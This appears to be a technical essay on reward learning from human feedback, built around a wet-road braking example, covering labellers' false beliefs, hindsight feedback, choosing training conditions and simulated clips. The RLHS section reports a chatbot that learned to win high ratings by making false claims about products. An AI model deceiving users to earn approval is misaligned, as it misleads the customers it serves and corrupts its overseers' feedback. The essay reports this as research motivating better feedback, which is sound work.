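Even a perfect estimate of labellers' beliefs about dry roads may not help estimate their beliefs about wet roads. GeReL has a separate set of believed probabilities for every state and action. If labellers rate only dry driving and expect the road to stay dry, their ratings don't depend on their beliefs about wet roads. The estimate for wet roads then stays at the prior, however many dry ratings there are.

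Three labellers might all know the dry skid rate and share the same reward:

| What the labeller thinks about rain | Believed wet skid rate | Value of late braking, dry | Value of late braking, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 0.5% | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| It is as dangerous as it really is | 10% | +0.75 | −4 |
| It is extremely dangerous | 40% | +0.75 | −19 |

The two labellers would give the same answers on dry roads, so no algorithm could tell them apart from those answers alone. Guessing wrong about either labeller's expectations distorts the inferred skid penalty. If engineers assume that the first labeller knows the wet skid rate, they infer a penalty of 2.5. If they assume that the second labeller thinks rain makes no difference, they infer a penalty of 1,000, and the car brakes early even on dry roads.

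Some methods can apply a belief inferred in one condition to another, but only because their designers assumed a link between the two. For Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues described players' beliefs with a few numbers, such as the speed of the game, which apply wherever the spacecraft is. Engineers could assume that a labeller misjudges grip by the same factor on every road. One estimate from a dry road would then be enough, but people judge grip largely by how a road looks, so the factor probably changes with the weather. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way in similar environments, and call this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Beliefs may also change while people work. Reddy and colleagues assume that they stay fixed, which seems more reasonable for an experienced operator than for someone in their first week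 of labelling wet roads.

The alternative is to measure beliefs about wet roads directly. In the game with known rewards, suppose a skid on the wet road loses the labeller 20 points. Late braking is then worth +0.9 to the labeller who thinks rain makes no difference, −1 to the well-informed one and −7 to the one who fears rain. They would choose it about 71%, 27% and 0.1% of the time, so a few dozen rounds would usually be enough to tell them apart. A labeller who dislikes gambling would also brake early and might seem to expect more skids. Engineers could check for this by stating the true odds in some rounds, because a labeller who believes those odds and still avoids the gamble does so from a dislike of risk, not a false belief about rain.

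## Correcting labellers' expectations before and during labelling

Estimating what labellers believe is difficult, and the estimate may be wrong. If engineers know something that labellers don't, such as how often cars skid on a wet road, telling the labellers may be simpler. Engineers can give labellers facts about the road, explain the car's limits, show them recent driving, or let them see how each clip ends.

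### Facts about the road

Most labellers would struggle to use a friction coefficient, because they would have to turn it into a stopping distance and then into a risk. If the coefficient falls from 0.8 on the dry road to 0.5 on the wet one, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 34 metres to stop instead of 26, assuming a reaction time of one second. A labeller who reads that the car needs 34 metres and has 30 can see the problem at once. A count of skids in earlier runs shows the risk even more directly.

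The count should be exact, because the right choice at the crossing changes at a skid rate of 2%. A labeller who reads only that the road is slippery might raise their estimate from 0.5% to 1.5% and still prefer late braking, while another might raise it to 40%.

The facts should leave labellers to choose by their own preferences, as the messages in Shaheen and colleagues' elf experiment did. But a message doesn't erase earlier beliefs. Among participants who read the same message, those who started out more worried about the edges tended to stay more worried. On ice, feedback was also about 0.17 standard deviations less cautious in the third game than in the first. Practice or tiredness could explain that, but it is a reason to check beliefs again during a long session.

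People can also learn the facts through practice. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, participants steered a delivery van around small practice maps before labelling, and each map was designed to teach one or two rules. Labellers could similarly practise braking on wet and dry roads in a simulator, but they would learn the simulator's level of grip even if it was wrong.

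### The car's limits and its recent driving

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about known limitations of the system, such as a vehicle's unusually limited turning radius or gaps in its training data. They warn that this works only if labellers can make sense of the information. For example, "the brakes sometimes engage 0.2 seconds late" probably means little to most people. It is much easier to picture the car stopping nearly 3 metres further on, which is the effect of that delay at 50 km/h.

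They also recommend alternating between labelling and training, and showing labellers driving by the latest version of the policy before each round. Engineers only have to run the current policy and record it. Labellers would also see how their answers affect the car, which may change how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people answered differently when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

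Recent clips show how well the car drives now, but Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief in terms of how it will drive after training. If labels were unlimited and noise-free, and the car could learn and carry out any policy, labellers should assume it will drive ideally. If the car's brakes are imprecise or labels are scarce, they should assume it will drive as well as it realistically can.

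Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a risky action that leads to a second choice, where the system either wins or loses. Labellers can influence only the first choice, so for them the system's later decision is a risk. If the system will choose the losing action more than half the time, labellers should prefer the safe alternative at the start.

When labellers judge an action by the car's current skill, their labels become outdated as the car improves. Suppose that early in training, 10% of the car's late stops on a dry road end in a skid. Labellers who know this value late braking at −4 and reject it. With practice, the skid rate falls to 0.5% and the value of late braking rises to +0.75. If the learner pools all the labels and scores the action itself, it needs about 2,700 new labels for every 1,000 old ones before late braking gets the higher score. The old labels may also prevent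 the improvement, because a car that learns to avoid late braking gets no practice at it.

Labels that assume ideal driving don't become outdated as the car improves, but they are dangerous if the car never drives ideally. If its skid rate never falls below 3%, late braking is worth −0.5, yet the labels still favour it. A reasonable compromise is to give labellers a forecast of how skilled the car will be when it enters service, and to collect new labels if the forecast changes. A reward on outcomes reduces this problem because engineers can update the skid rate and keep the labels.

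### Judging outcomes instead of forecasting them

Labellers who see what happened after a clip have less to predict. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, with chatbots that advise shoppers, restaurant customers and students choosing courses.

In the shop, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With ordinary feedback, the labeller compares two conversations before learning whether the purchases were suitable, whereas with hindsight feedback, a simulator first shows whether each purchase has the feature.

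A large language model played both the customer and the labeller during training, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for each task. When a chatbot based on Llama 2 was trained on ordinary feedback, its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the purchases scored −0.71. The chatbot had learned to please customers by making false claims about the products. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and the purchases scored 0.18.

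Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try chatbots based on Llama 3, half using each version. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable. Buyers could return their purchases.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on ordinary feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
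| Score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returns | 64% | 23% |

The ratings people gave before seeing the outcome are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The study shows that people change their ratings when they see an outcome, at least when it is as clear as a missing feature. It doesn't show that human labellers would train a better chatbot, because people tested only the finished ones.

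### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulator makes mistakes. The chatbot can earn a better rating under ordinary feedback by making the customer too optimistic, but it gains nothing by distorting expectations under hindsight feedback, because the simulator works out the result without reference to what the chatbot said. In one test, they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller and less accurate model, and the purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

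That test covered a less accurate simulation of the same kind of shopping, but not a simulator that is consistently wrong about a new condition. If a driving simulator gives a wet road the grip of a dry one, about 1 in 200 simulated late stops will end in a skid. Labellers who correctly expected 1 in 10 would then seem to have evidence that they were too cautious. Their new labels would be worse than their old ones, but the labellers would probably feel more confident about the new ones.

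The car may also train in the same simulator that produces the outcomes. It can then learn manoeuvres that work only because the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, and labellers will see those manoeuvres succeed. The simulator's errors are then no longer independent of the car's behaviour, so the argument for tolerating them no longer applies.

### When a bad decision ends well

A product in the shop either has the feature or doesn't, but the same decision on a wet road can end well or badly. This variation causes problems even with a perfect simulator.

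Suppose a well-informed labeller compares late and early braking in clips that continue until the car has stopped or skidded, and judges them by what happened. Nine in ten late-braking clips end in a safe stop, and the labeller prefers these to early braking 73% of the time because the car saved time. They almost never prefer a skid. They therefore choose late braking in about 66% of comparisons, and a learner that scores only the action gives it +0.65. If the same labeller had judged clips that ended before the outcome, using the true skid rate, they would have chosen late braking only 2% of the time, and the learned score would have been −4.

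Seeing the outcomes has made this labeller's feedback much worse. Each choice records which clip ended better, but not by how much, so nine small gains count for more than one disaster. One solution is to include the outcome in the reward model's input so that it can score safe stops and skids separately, although the choices still give little information about how much worse a skid is. Another is to show the labeller a tally of many runs, with 90 safe stops and 10 skids, and ask whether braking late was a good decision.

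Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that winning a lottery is better than losing, but buying a ticket is a poor decision. They suggest collecting separate labels for outcomes and decisions, since each provides information the other doesn't.

### Teaching people which judgement to make

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people will make the judgement that engineers ask for. Participants compared short journeys by the delivery van, which earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers tried to get them to choose according to either the partial-return model or the regret-based preference model. In most of the experiments, the result of each action was certain. The regret-based preference model then amounts to choosing the journey with the higher possible final score, and the partial-return model to choosing the one with the higher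 score so far.

In one experiment, the screen displayed the relevant scores beside each pair. Displaying the scores requires knowing the true reward, so this experiment only tests whether people can be influenced. In the others, participants either learned to calculate the scores themselves and practised with feedback, or just saw a different question. The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended model, first in the control group and then in the intervention group.

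| Intervention | Partial-return model | Regret-based preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores displayed | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, then labelling in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then labelling in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Training worked for both preference models in the same game, but only partial-return training carried over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating possible final scores tired people in the regret-trained group. That group reported more difficulty focusing than the partial-return group (2.4 versus 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 7). The control group also matched the regret-based model 73% of the time without any training, which left less room for improvement.

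Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised agreement with the partial-return model by about 10 percentage points, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not help. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the decision-making question lowered agreement with its intended model from 65.9% to 61.2%, although the difference was not statistically significant. This version most closely resembles a wet road, because a good decision could turn out badly. Engineers therefore shouldn't rely on a question alone to make labellers separate a decision from its outcome.

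The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Their significance tests also treat each label as independent, although labels from the same person probably resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate.

Better agreement usually led to better rewards. Partial-return training in the same game was the exception because the clips included too few pairs in which one journey reached its destination early. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, the learned rewards improved.

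All these participants had learned how the game worked, so the training changed how they used their beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves. A labeller who thinks the wet skid rate is 0.5% and learns to judge decisions carefully will approve of late braking even more consistently. However, if the clips continue until the outcome, partial-return training should reduce the influence of false expectations, because it teaches people to ignore what might happen later.

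### Can watching correct a false belief?

Shaheen and colleagues doubted that watching the system act is enough to correct a cautious person's false belief, but they did not test this. A calculation for the crossing suggests that their doubt is justified and that optimists also learn slowly.

Suppose an optimistic labeller's belief in a 0.5% skid rate rests on remembering 200 late stops and one skid, and they give each new clip the same weight as a memory. On a wet road where 10% of late stops end in a skid, their estimate passes 2% after about 38 clips. If they blame half of the skids on something else, such as a worn tyre, it takes about 100. (Shaheen and colleagues suggest that people may protect their beliefs by explaining away surprising outcomes.)

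A pessimistic labeller who remembers two skids in 20 late stops might put the skid rate on dry roads at 10%. It would take about 107 clips of late braking on a dry road to bring that estimate below 2%. But the labeller keeps choosing early braking, so the car learns to brake early and produces no such clips. Showing the labeller recent driving by the current policy therefore won't supply the missing evidence.

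Engineers can avoid this by making the car brake late on a test track, whatever the labellers prefer, and recording every result. Reading a written tally is faster than watching the clips. If the optimist trusts a tally of 10 skids in 100 wet runs, their estimate rises to 3.7% immediately. A tally of one skid in 200 dry runs lowers the pessimist's estimate to 1.4%.

### Calibration and steering

A company can use clips of its system to correct labellers' beliefs or to manipulate them. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the clips represent how the system really behaves. Truthful calibration uses unfiltered clips of the current policy driving, including its failures. Hiding the failures steers labellers towards the answers the company wants and makes the learned reward less reliable.

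Staged clips from a test track don't fit this definition neatly, because a car that normally brakes early would not have produced them. Showing them can still be honest if labellers know that engineers chose the action and that the tally includes every run, but choosing which outcomes to show would be steering.

Accurate statements can also mislead. "The car stopped safely 90 times" and "the car skidded 10 times" may describe the same test but could leave different impressions, so labellers should see both numbers.

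Training people to follow a rule is more transparent than selecting which clips they see, but their labels may no longer express what they want. In the same-game training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for the regret-based preference model. Someone who only half accepts a rule but follows it is labelling which clip scores better under that rule, not necessarily which driving they approve of.

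### A protocol for a wet-road dataset

The following procedure combines these ideas. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. Labellers watch a late and an early approach on the wet road, both cut off before the outcome. They estimate how many of 1,000 such approaches would end in a skid, then repeat the estimate for a car that always brakes at exactly the intended moment. Comparing the answers helps to separate doubts about the road from doubts about the car. A five-point scale would be too coarse here, because it might not distinguish 1% from 3%.
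2. They compare a few pairs of unfinished clips, which gives engineers a sample of labels based on their original beliefs.
3. They read the measured numbers of skids and safe stops, the distance the car needs and has available, and its usual braking delay. The text recommends neither choice. A short quiz checks that they have understood it.
4. They compare further pairs and see how each clip ended, along with a tally of all the runs from the same approach. They answer separately which clip ended better and which showed the better decision.
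5. They repeat the skid estimates after reading the facts and again at the end of the session.

A small group, chosen at random, should skip the first step, because asking people about skids may itself make them more cautious. Comparing this group's labels with everyone else's would measure that effect.

Engineers should store each label with the question, the labeller's latest skid estimates, the exact facts shown and the version of the policy. They should also record where the clip ended, whether the outcome came from a test track or a simulator, and the grip setting if it was simulated. If a later test changes the measured skid rate from 10% to 6%, they can find every label that relied on the old figure.

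Some labellers will finish the session still believing that the wet skid rate is below 2%. Engineers can keep these labellers' answers about which clip ended better, since those depend little on a forecast, but should not treat their judgements of decisions as well informed. But a labeller who estimates 10% and still favours late braking may mind skids less than the engineers assumed. Removing that person's labels for this reason would be another form of steering.

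## Choosing conditions, scenarios and types of feedback

The protocol in the previous section corrects labellers' expectations on one kind of road. Engineers also have to decide which roads to collect labels on, what the clips should show, and whether to ask for comparisons or another type of feedback. If they choose well, they can determine a reward with far fewer labels, provided that labellers judge each road correctly.

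### What a second road adds

Suppose engineers know that the time saved by braking late is worth 1, but don't know how much labellers mind a skid. Call this penalty $c$, and suppose its true value is still 50. A labeller who knows the skid rate $p$ values late braking at $1 - pc$, and so prefers it when $c$ is below $1/p$. On the dry road, where $p$ is 0.5%, a preference for late braking implies only that $c$ is below 200, and ten thousand more such preferences would not narrow the range. On the wet road, where $p$ is 10%, a single preference for early braking implies that $c$ is above 10.

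Each road therefore tests whether the cost $c$ is above a particular number, which engineers can choose. Labellers prefer to brake early on a damp road with a skid rate of 2.2%, which shows that $c$ is above about 45. A road with a skid rate of 1% tests whether $c$ is above 100, and the result is that it is not. Together, the four roads narrow $c$ to between about 45 and 100.

Under Bradley-Terry, the choice rates are informative too. Dry-road labellers choose late braking 68% of the time, which implies a value of +0.75 and hence a cost of 50. But this works only if the time saved is worth exactly 1. If engineers have to learn that bonus as well, and call it $b$, the dry labels give one equation with two unknowns:

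$$b - 0.005c = 0.75$$

A bonus $b$ of 1 and a cost $c$ of 50 satisfy the equation $b - 0.005c = 0.75$, but so do a bonus of 0.75 and a cost of 0. The wet labels give a second equation, $b - 0.1c = -4$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.095c = 4.75$, so $c$ is 50 and $b$ is 1.

This works in practice only if the roads' skid rates differ enough. If the second road had a skid rate of 0.6%, late braking there would be worth 0.70. The estimated penalty for a skid would then be the difference between 0.75 and 0.70, divided by the 0.001 difference in skid rates, so an error of 0.05 in either value would shift the estimate by 50. With the wet road, the same error shifts it by about 0.5.

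### Why one condition may never be enough

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that some ambiguity about the reward can remain after any amount of feedback from one environment. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as prompt arrivals and skids, and that each piece of feedback ranks one stretch of behaviour above another.

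On the dry road, late braking produces 1 more prompt arrival and 0.005 more skids than early braking. Raising the weight on a skid by 1 and lowering the weight on a prompt arrival by 0.005 therefore changes no dry-road label. On the wet road, late braking produces 1 more prompt arrival and 0.1 more skids, so the same change raises its value relative to early braking by 0.095. Repeating the change eventually reverses the wet-road labels.

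The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose a second environment can produce a difference in features that no combination of differences in the first can match. Part of that difference is at right angles to every difference the first environment can produce. Adding this part to the true weights leaves all feedback in the first environment unchanged, and adding enough of it reverses some comparison in the second. The amount needed may be large, so engineers who already know that the weights lie within narrow limits could rule out some of these false rewards.

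Environments also differ in how much they reveal about the reward. Larian and colleagues find, in an example with two small grids, that every reward consistent with the best behaviour in the first grid is also consistent with the best behaviour in the second, but not the reverse. Someone who had fully taught the task in the first grid would gain nothing by also teaching it in the second.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises older results for demonstrations. It credits Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) with showing that an expert's behaviour under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward, apart from a constant added everywhere. This result requires the expert to choose better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness.

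Demonstrations from a single condition cannot reveal a potential-based shaping bonus averaged over the possible next states. That average depends on the transition probabilities, which differ between dry and wet roads, so a change to the reward that is hidden in dry-road demonstrations may show up in wet-road ones. Using both sets leaves undetected only the changes that are hidden in both.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use angles to measure how much the two sets of hidden changes differ. Each set can be pictured as a plane, and two planes that cross share a line. In the ideal case, the shared line consists of adding the same constant to every reward, which is harmless. If the angle between the planes is large enough, demonstrations from both roads yield a reward that works under any dynamics. If the planes nearly coincide, demonstrations from both roads reveal little more than demonstrations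 from one, but a reward learned on one road transfers reliably to the other.

### Which road to label next

The Bradley-Terry model also shows how much one comparison reveals about the skid cost. If $q$ is the chance that a labeller chooses late braking, the information in one label (known in statistics as Fisher information) is

$$p^2 \, q(1-q)$$

The first factor is larger on slippery roads because the penalty affects the choice more strongly there. The second is largest when labellers are evenly split and shrinks as they agree more. With a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 50, a skid rate of about 5.6% gives the best balance between the two.

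| Road | Skid rate | Chance of choosing late braking | Labels that match one from the best road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5% | 68% | 70 |
| Damp (best) | 5.6% | 14% | 1 |
| Wet | 10% | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| Icy | 30% | 0.00008% | 5,100 |

Labels from ice are almost useless for measuring the cost, although engineers might expect the worst weather to be the most informative. Practically everyone brakes early on ice, whether they put the cost at 50 or 500.

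The best road depends on the penalty labellers assign to a skid, which engineers are trying to estimate. If their first guess is 10, the formula recommends a road with a 28% skid rate. Labellers whose real penalty is 50 would choose late braking there about once in 440,000 comparisons, so the labels would be wasted.

To address this problem, Villin and colleagues start with a warm-up in which an expert demonstrates the task in each available condition. Once the learner has a rough estimate of the reward, it calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each condition depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It then requests demonstrations in the condition where that dependence is strongest, updates the estimate and repeats the process.

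They prove that, with high probability, the return lost in any of the available conditions is at most roughly

$$\frac{d_\star \, d_U}{N}$$

where $N$ is the total number of demonstrations and $d_U$ is the number of independent parts of the reward that the conditions can reveal. The factor $d_\star$ is similar but also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The number of available conditions does not appear, although it does lengthen the warm-up. If the learner simply kept cycling through the conditions, the guarantee would get worse as the list grew.

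For a condition outside the list, the bound has a second term for the parts of the reward that no available condition reveals, and more demonstrations cannot reduce this term. For instance, if no road in the dataset has water deep enough to float a car, the penalty for floating may stay wrong however many demonstrations engineers collect. The theory also assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are.

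In one set of simulations, Villin and colleagues gave each learner 100 demonstrations and ten training conditions, then measured the largest loss across 1,000 unseen conditions. The table gives that loss multiplied by 100. In the evenly varied sets, all pairs of conditions differed by similar amounts, while in the uneven sets, some conditions were much more unusual than others.

| Where the demonstrations came from | Evenly varied conditions | Unevenly varied conditions |
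|---|---|---|
| One fixed condition | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Each condition in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

In the evenly varied sets, using ten conditions instead of one cut the loss by more than 80%, and actively choosing among them added little. In the uneven sets, active choice from the start lowered the loss by about a third compared with taking the conditions in turn. The version that skips the warm-up did best in both kinds of set, even though the guarantee doesn't cover it. Villin and colleagues think their warm-up, which used a third of the budget, was longer than necessary.

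In a second test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes. With active choice and no warm-up, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it cycled through the mazes. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were worth the same. The same method could work for driving clips. At a junction where late braking saves no time and cannot cause a skid, any preference for early braking must come from something else, such as comfort.

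Changing the condition is often the expensive part, for example if a company has to flood a test track. The learner can collect a batch of demonstrations on each visit to a condition, up to a limit, without weakening the theoretical guarantee. Another version picks every condition in advance, so the company could book its track once, but in the simulations the rewards this version learned generally transferred less well to unseen conditions.

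### Choosing feedback within a condition

After choosing a road, engineers still have to choose the feedback. Larian and colleagues propose an algorithm called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT) that makes both choices. It first lists every distinct constraint on the reward that any feedback in any training environment could supply. It then adds environments one at a time, each time taking the one that supplies the most missing constraints. Once the chosen environments cover the list, it selects pieces of feedback from them in the same way.

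HSCOT was tested on two families of simulated grids, one of which contained lava. Each run used 50 grids and held back ten for testing. Rewards taught by HSCOT lost nothing in the held-back grids without lava and almost nothing in those with it. A baseline that spread the same number of queries at random did worse throughout. HSCOT also used slightly fewer environments. With demonstrations in the lava grids, for example, it used an average of 5.5, compared with 7.1 for the baseline.

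This comparison favours HSCOT, because its teacher uses the true reward to work out which constraints are available, while the random baseline uses it only to answer queries. Engineers who need labellers don't know the true reward, so the result is better evidence of how little feedback could be enough than of how well engineers would choose it.

Larian and colleagues compare four types of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, corrections to a proposed path, and emergency stops. With five queries of each type, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because showing the best action in a state rules out all the alternatives at once, whereas a comparison supplies only one constraint. By 15 to 20 queries, comparisons had nearly caught up, but corrections and emergency stops still left a wide range of possible rewards.

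With unlimited queries, comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than any other type of feedback. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since in the theory a labeller can compare any two trajectories, including every pair that the other types could produce. With few queries, however, random comparisons can be a poor choice. In the lava grids they did worse than random emergency stops, because stops tended to happen just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. Random clips of late braking on a dry road have the same weakness, because only one in 200 shows a skid.

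### When labellers misjudge one of the roads

All these methods assume feedback is correct in every condition. The teacher in HSCOT knows the true reward and the dynamics of every training environment, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. Villin and colleagues study an expert who acts on the true dynamics.

Suppose instead that labellers assign a skid a penalty of 50 but believe that a wet road is as safe as a dry one. They prefer late braking on both. A learner that knows the real skid rates, and assumes the labellers do too, concludes from the dry labels that the penalty is below 200 and from the wet labels that it is below 10. The learner therefore settles on a penalty below 10, which is consistent with all the labels.

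Labellers whose cost is 50 prefer late braking whenever they believe the skid rate is below 2%, so each of the four possible combinations of preferences corresponds to a pair of beliefs.

| Preferred in the dry | Preferred in the wet | Inferred cost | Believed skid rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Early | 10 to 200 | Dry below 2%, wet above 2% |
| Late | Late | Below 10 | Both below 2% |
| Early | Early | Above 200 | Both above 2% |
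| Early | Late | No cost fits | Dry above 2%, wet below 2% |

The labels contradict each other only in the last row, where the dry labels imply a cost above 200 and the wet labels imply one below 10. A single labeller would produce this pattern only if they believed that rain makes the road safer, which hardly anyone does. But a company could produce it by accident if anxious people labelled the dry clips and optimistic people labelled the wet ones.

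Using choice rates instead of simple preferences can make the problem worse. The mistaken labellers choose late braking 68% of the time on both roads. If engineers are also learning the time bonus, these rates give the equations $b - 0.005c = 0.75$ and $b - 0.1c = 0.75$, whose only solution is a bonus of 0.75 and a skid cost of 0. With dry labels alone, the engineers would have known that the skid cost was undetermined, but adding labels from the second road leads them to a reward that ignores skids.

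If the engineers fix the bonus at 1, the model can no longer fit the labels perfectly. With 1,000 correct dry labels and 1,000 mistaken wet ones, the best-fitting cost is about 2.6, much closer to the 2.5 that the wet labels alone would give than to the 50 that the dry labels alone would give. The fitted model predicts that labellers choose late braking 73% of the time in the dry, but the observed rate is 68%. A thousand labels are enough to detect this discrepancy. But the engineers might well respond by letting the bonus vary, which would remove the discrepancy and reduce the fitted cost to 0.

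An algorithm that picks informative conditions can amplify errors caused by labellers' false beliefs. It directs labellers to the roads where their answers most affect the estimate, so a false belief about one of those roads also affects the estimate most.

Adding a third road condition can sometimes reveal the mistake. Suppose the same labellers correctly believe that late braking on ice leads to a skid 30% of the time. They almost never choose it, but a reward with a skid penalty of 0 predicts that they will choose it 68% of the time. A few icy clips would show this conflict. Engineers would have to look at the choice rates, though, because knowing only that labellers prefer early braking on ice implies that the penalty is above 3.3 but does not rule out a penalty below 10.

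Even a clear conflict doesn't show which labels are wrong. Labellers might know all three skid rates and still dislike late braking on ice. Asking them about the skid rate, as in the labelling protocol, would help distinguish a dislike of the ride from a false belief.

Some false beliefs can't be detected no matter how many roads the labellers see. If labellers underestimate every skid rate $p$ by a factor of ten, they value late braking at $1 - (p/10) \times 50 = 1 - 5p$. A skid penalty of 5 then fits their labels perfectly on every road. A car trained with that penalty brakes late whenever the skid rate is below 20%, including on the wet road.

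Villin and colleagues consider an imperfect expert, who pursues a slightly wrong objective or acts more randomly than the learner assumes. They show that the rewards learned from such an expert still transfer, but with an additional loss proportional to the expert's own. More demonstrations cannot remove this loss. Their analysis requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the expert's behaviour in every condition. A single reward can explain the behaviour of the labellers who divide every risk by ten, but it is not close to the true one, because its penalty for skidding is only a tenth as large.

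### Scenarios that are too rare or dangerous to film

The most useful clips at the crossing show skids, and the obvious way to get them is to make cars skid. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose generating the clips instead. Their method, ReQueST, first uses recorded behaviour to train a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses this model to construct four kinds of clip:

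- clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- clips that the reward model scores very highly
- clips that it scores very low
- clips that are unlike anything labelled so far.

A user marks each step in a clip as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model retrains on these labels, and the process repeats. High-scoring clips are included so that the user can correct errors, such as a top score for a skid, before any car drives using the reward.

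In a simple navigation task, Reddy and colleagues trained reward models with the agent starting in one corner of a square, then tested them with the agent starting in the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that learned only from real behaviour in the training setting hardly ever encountered the trap. In the test, their agents never completed the task and had a failure rate of 75%. ReQueST, which used invented scenarios, recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The researchers designed the task as a sanity check that would favour invented scenarios. When they tested the agents from the original corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

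In a car-racing video game seen from above, ReQueST earned more reward than methods that used only real driving, mainly because those methods produced few clips of a car leaving the road. Of the four kinds of generated clip, the low-scoring ones, which showed the car going off the road as quickly as possible, mattered most. The training and test races had the same physics and starting positions, so this is evidence that generated clips can teach a reward model about rare failures, but not that the reward transfers to a new condition. Simulated users supplied all the labels.

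ReQueST has an advantage when labellers hold false beliefs, because they label what happens in a clip rather than predict it. A labeller who thinks slides are rare can still see that a sliding car is unsafe. However, engineers fix the value of each category in advance. In the racing game, a new stretch of road was worth +10 and going off the road was worth −1. The labels therefore identify bad outcomes but don't measure how bad they are compared with a delay, which is the number in question at the crossing.

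The generated clips also depend on the learned model of the environment. If that model was trained on dry roads, a clip of a car braking late in the rain would show it stopping as if the road were dry. ReQueST can make clips less realistic so that they include events that are unlikely under the model. This was essential in the navigation task, but realistic clips worked better in the racing game.

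In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with human contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional world without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the world to provide data for the simulator. Rating each moment of the simulated clips by drawing curves took only about 10 hours.

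Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard method, and all of these falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The agent ate about two of the three apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning.

The simpler labels of good, neutral and unsafe worked badly. Only about 10 of the first 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples to learn from, and its agent barely managed to eat one apple. A wet-road dataset with ten skids could have the same problem.

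Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, then built a new simulator and collected new feedback. The resulting agent was not significantly less safe. This is encouraging for driving because it suggests a company might not need to film real skids. But the contractors could see when the agent was approaching the edge, and they were instructed to give negative scores close to it.

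The method relies on people recognising danger, or at least the approach to it. Rahtz and colleagues describe an exception in which a robot grips a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, and the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. Braking late on a wet road is a similar case, because it looks like ordinary braking until the tyres slip. The researchers also stress that people need high-quality simulated video to give meaningful feedback. A simulator that blurred the sheen on the road or the start of a slide would remove the few clues labellers have.

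### Asking in a different way

Collecting several types of feedback may not reveal an error if the same mistaken belief affects all of them. Labellers who think the wet road is safe would choose late braking in a comparison and brake late in a demonstration. They would correct an early stop by moving the braking point closer to the crossing, and they would leave the emergency button alone as the car approached. All four responses imply a skid cost below 10, so engineers could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

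The elf experiment by Shaheen and colleagues supports this worry, since beliefs influenced all three types of feedback it tested. Combining demonstrations with another type of feedback worked very well in the simulations by Larian and colleagues, but the teacher made no mistakes, so the simulations could not show whether one type of feedback corrects mistakes in another.

Some types of feedback give labellers a better chance of discovering their own mistake. Someone who demonstrates late braking on a wet test track will skid about once in ten attempts and may start to brake earlier. Someone who presses the emergency button when a car begins to slide shows that they mind skids, even if they had thought skids were rare. Seeing the outcome helps in both cases, and comparisons can also include outcomes.

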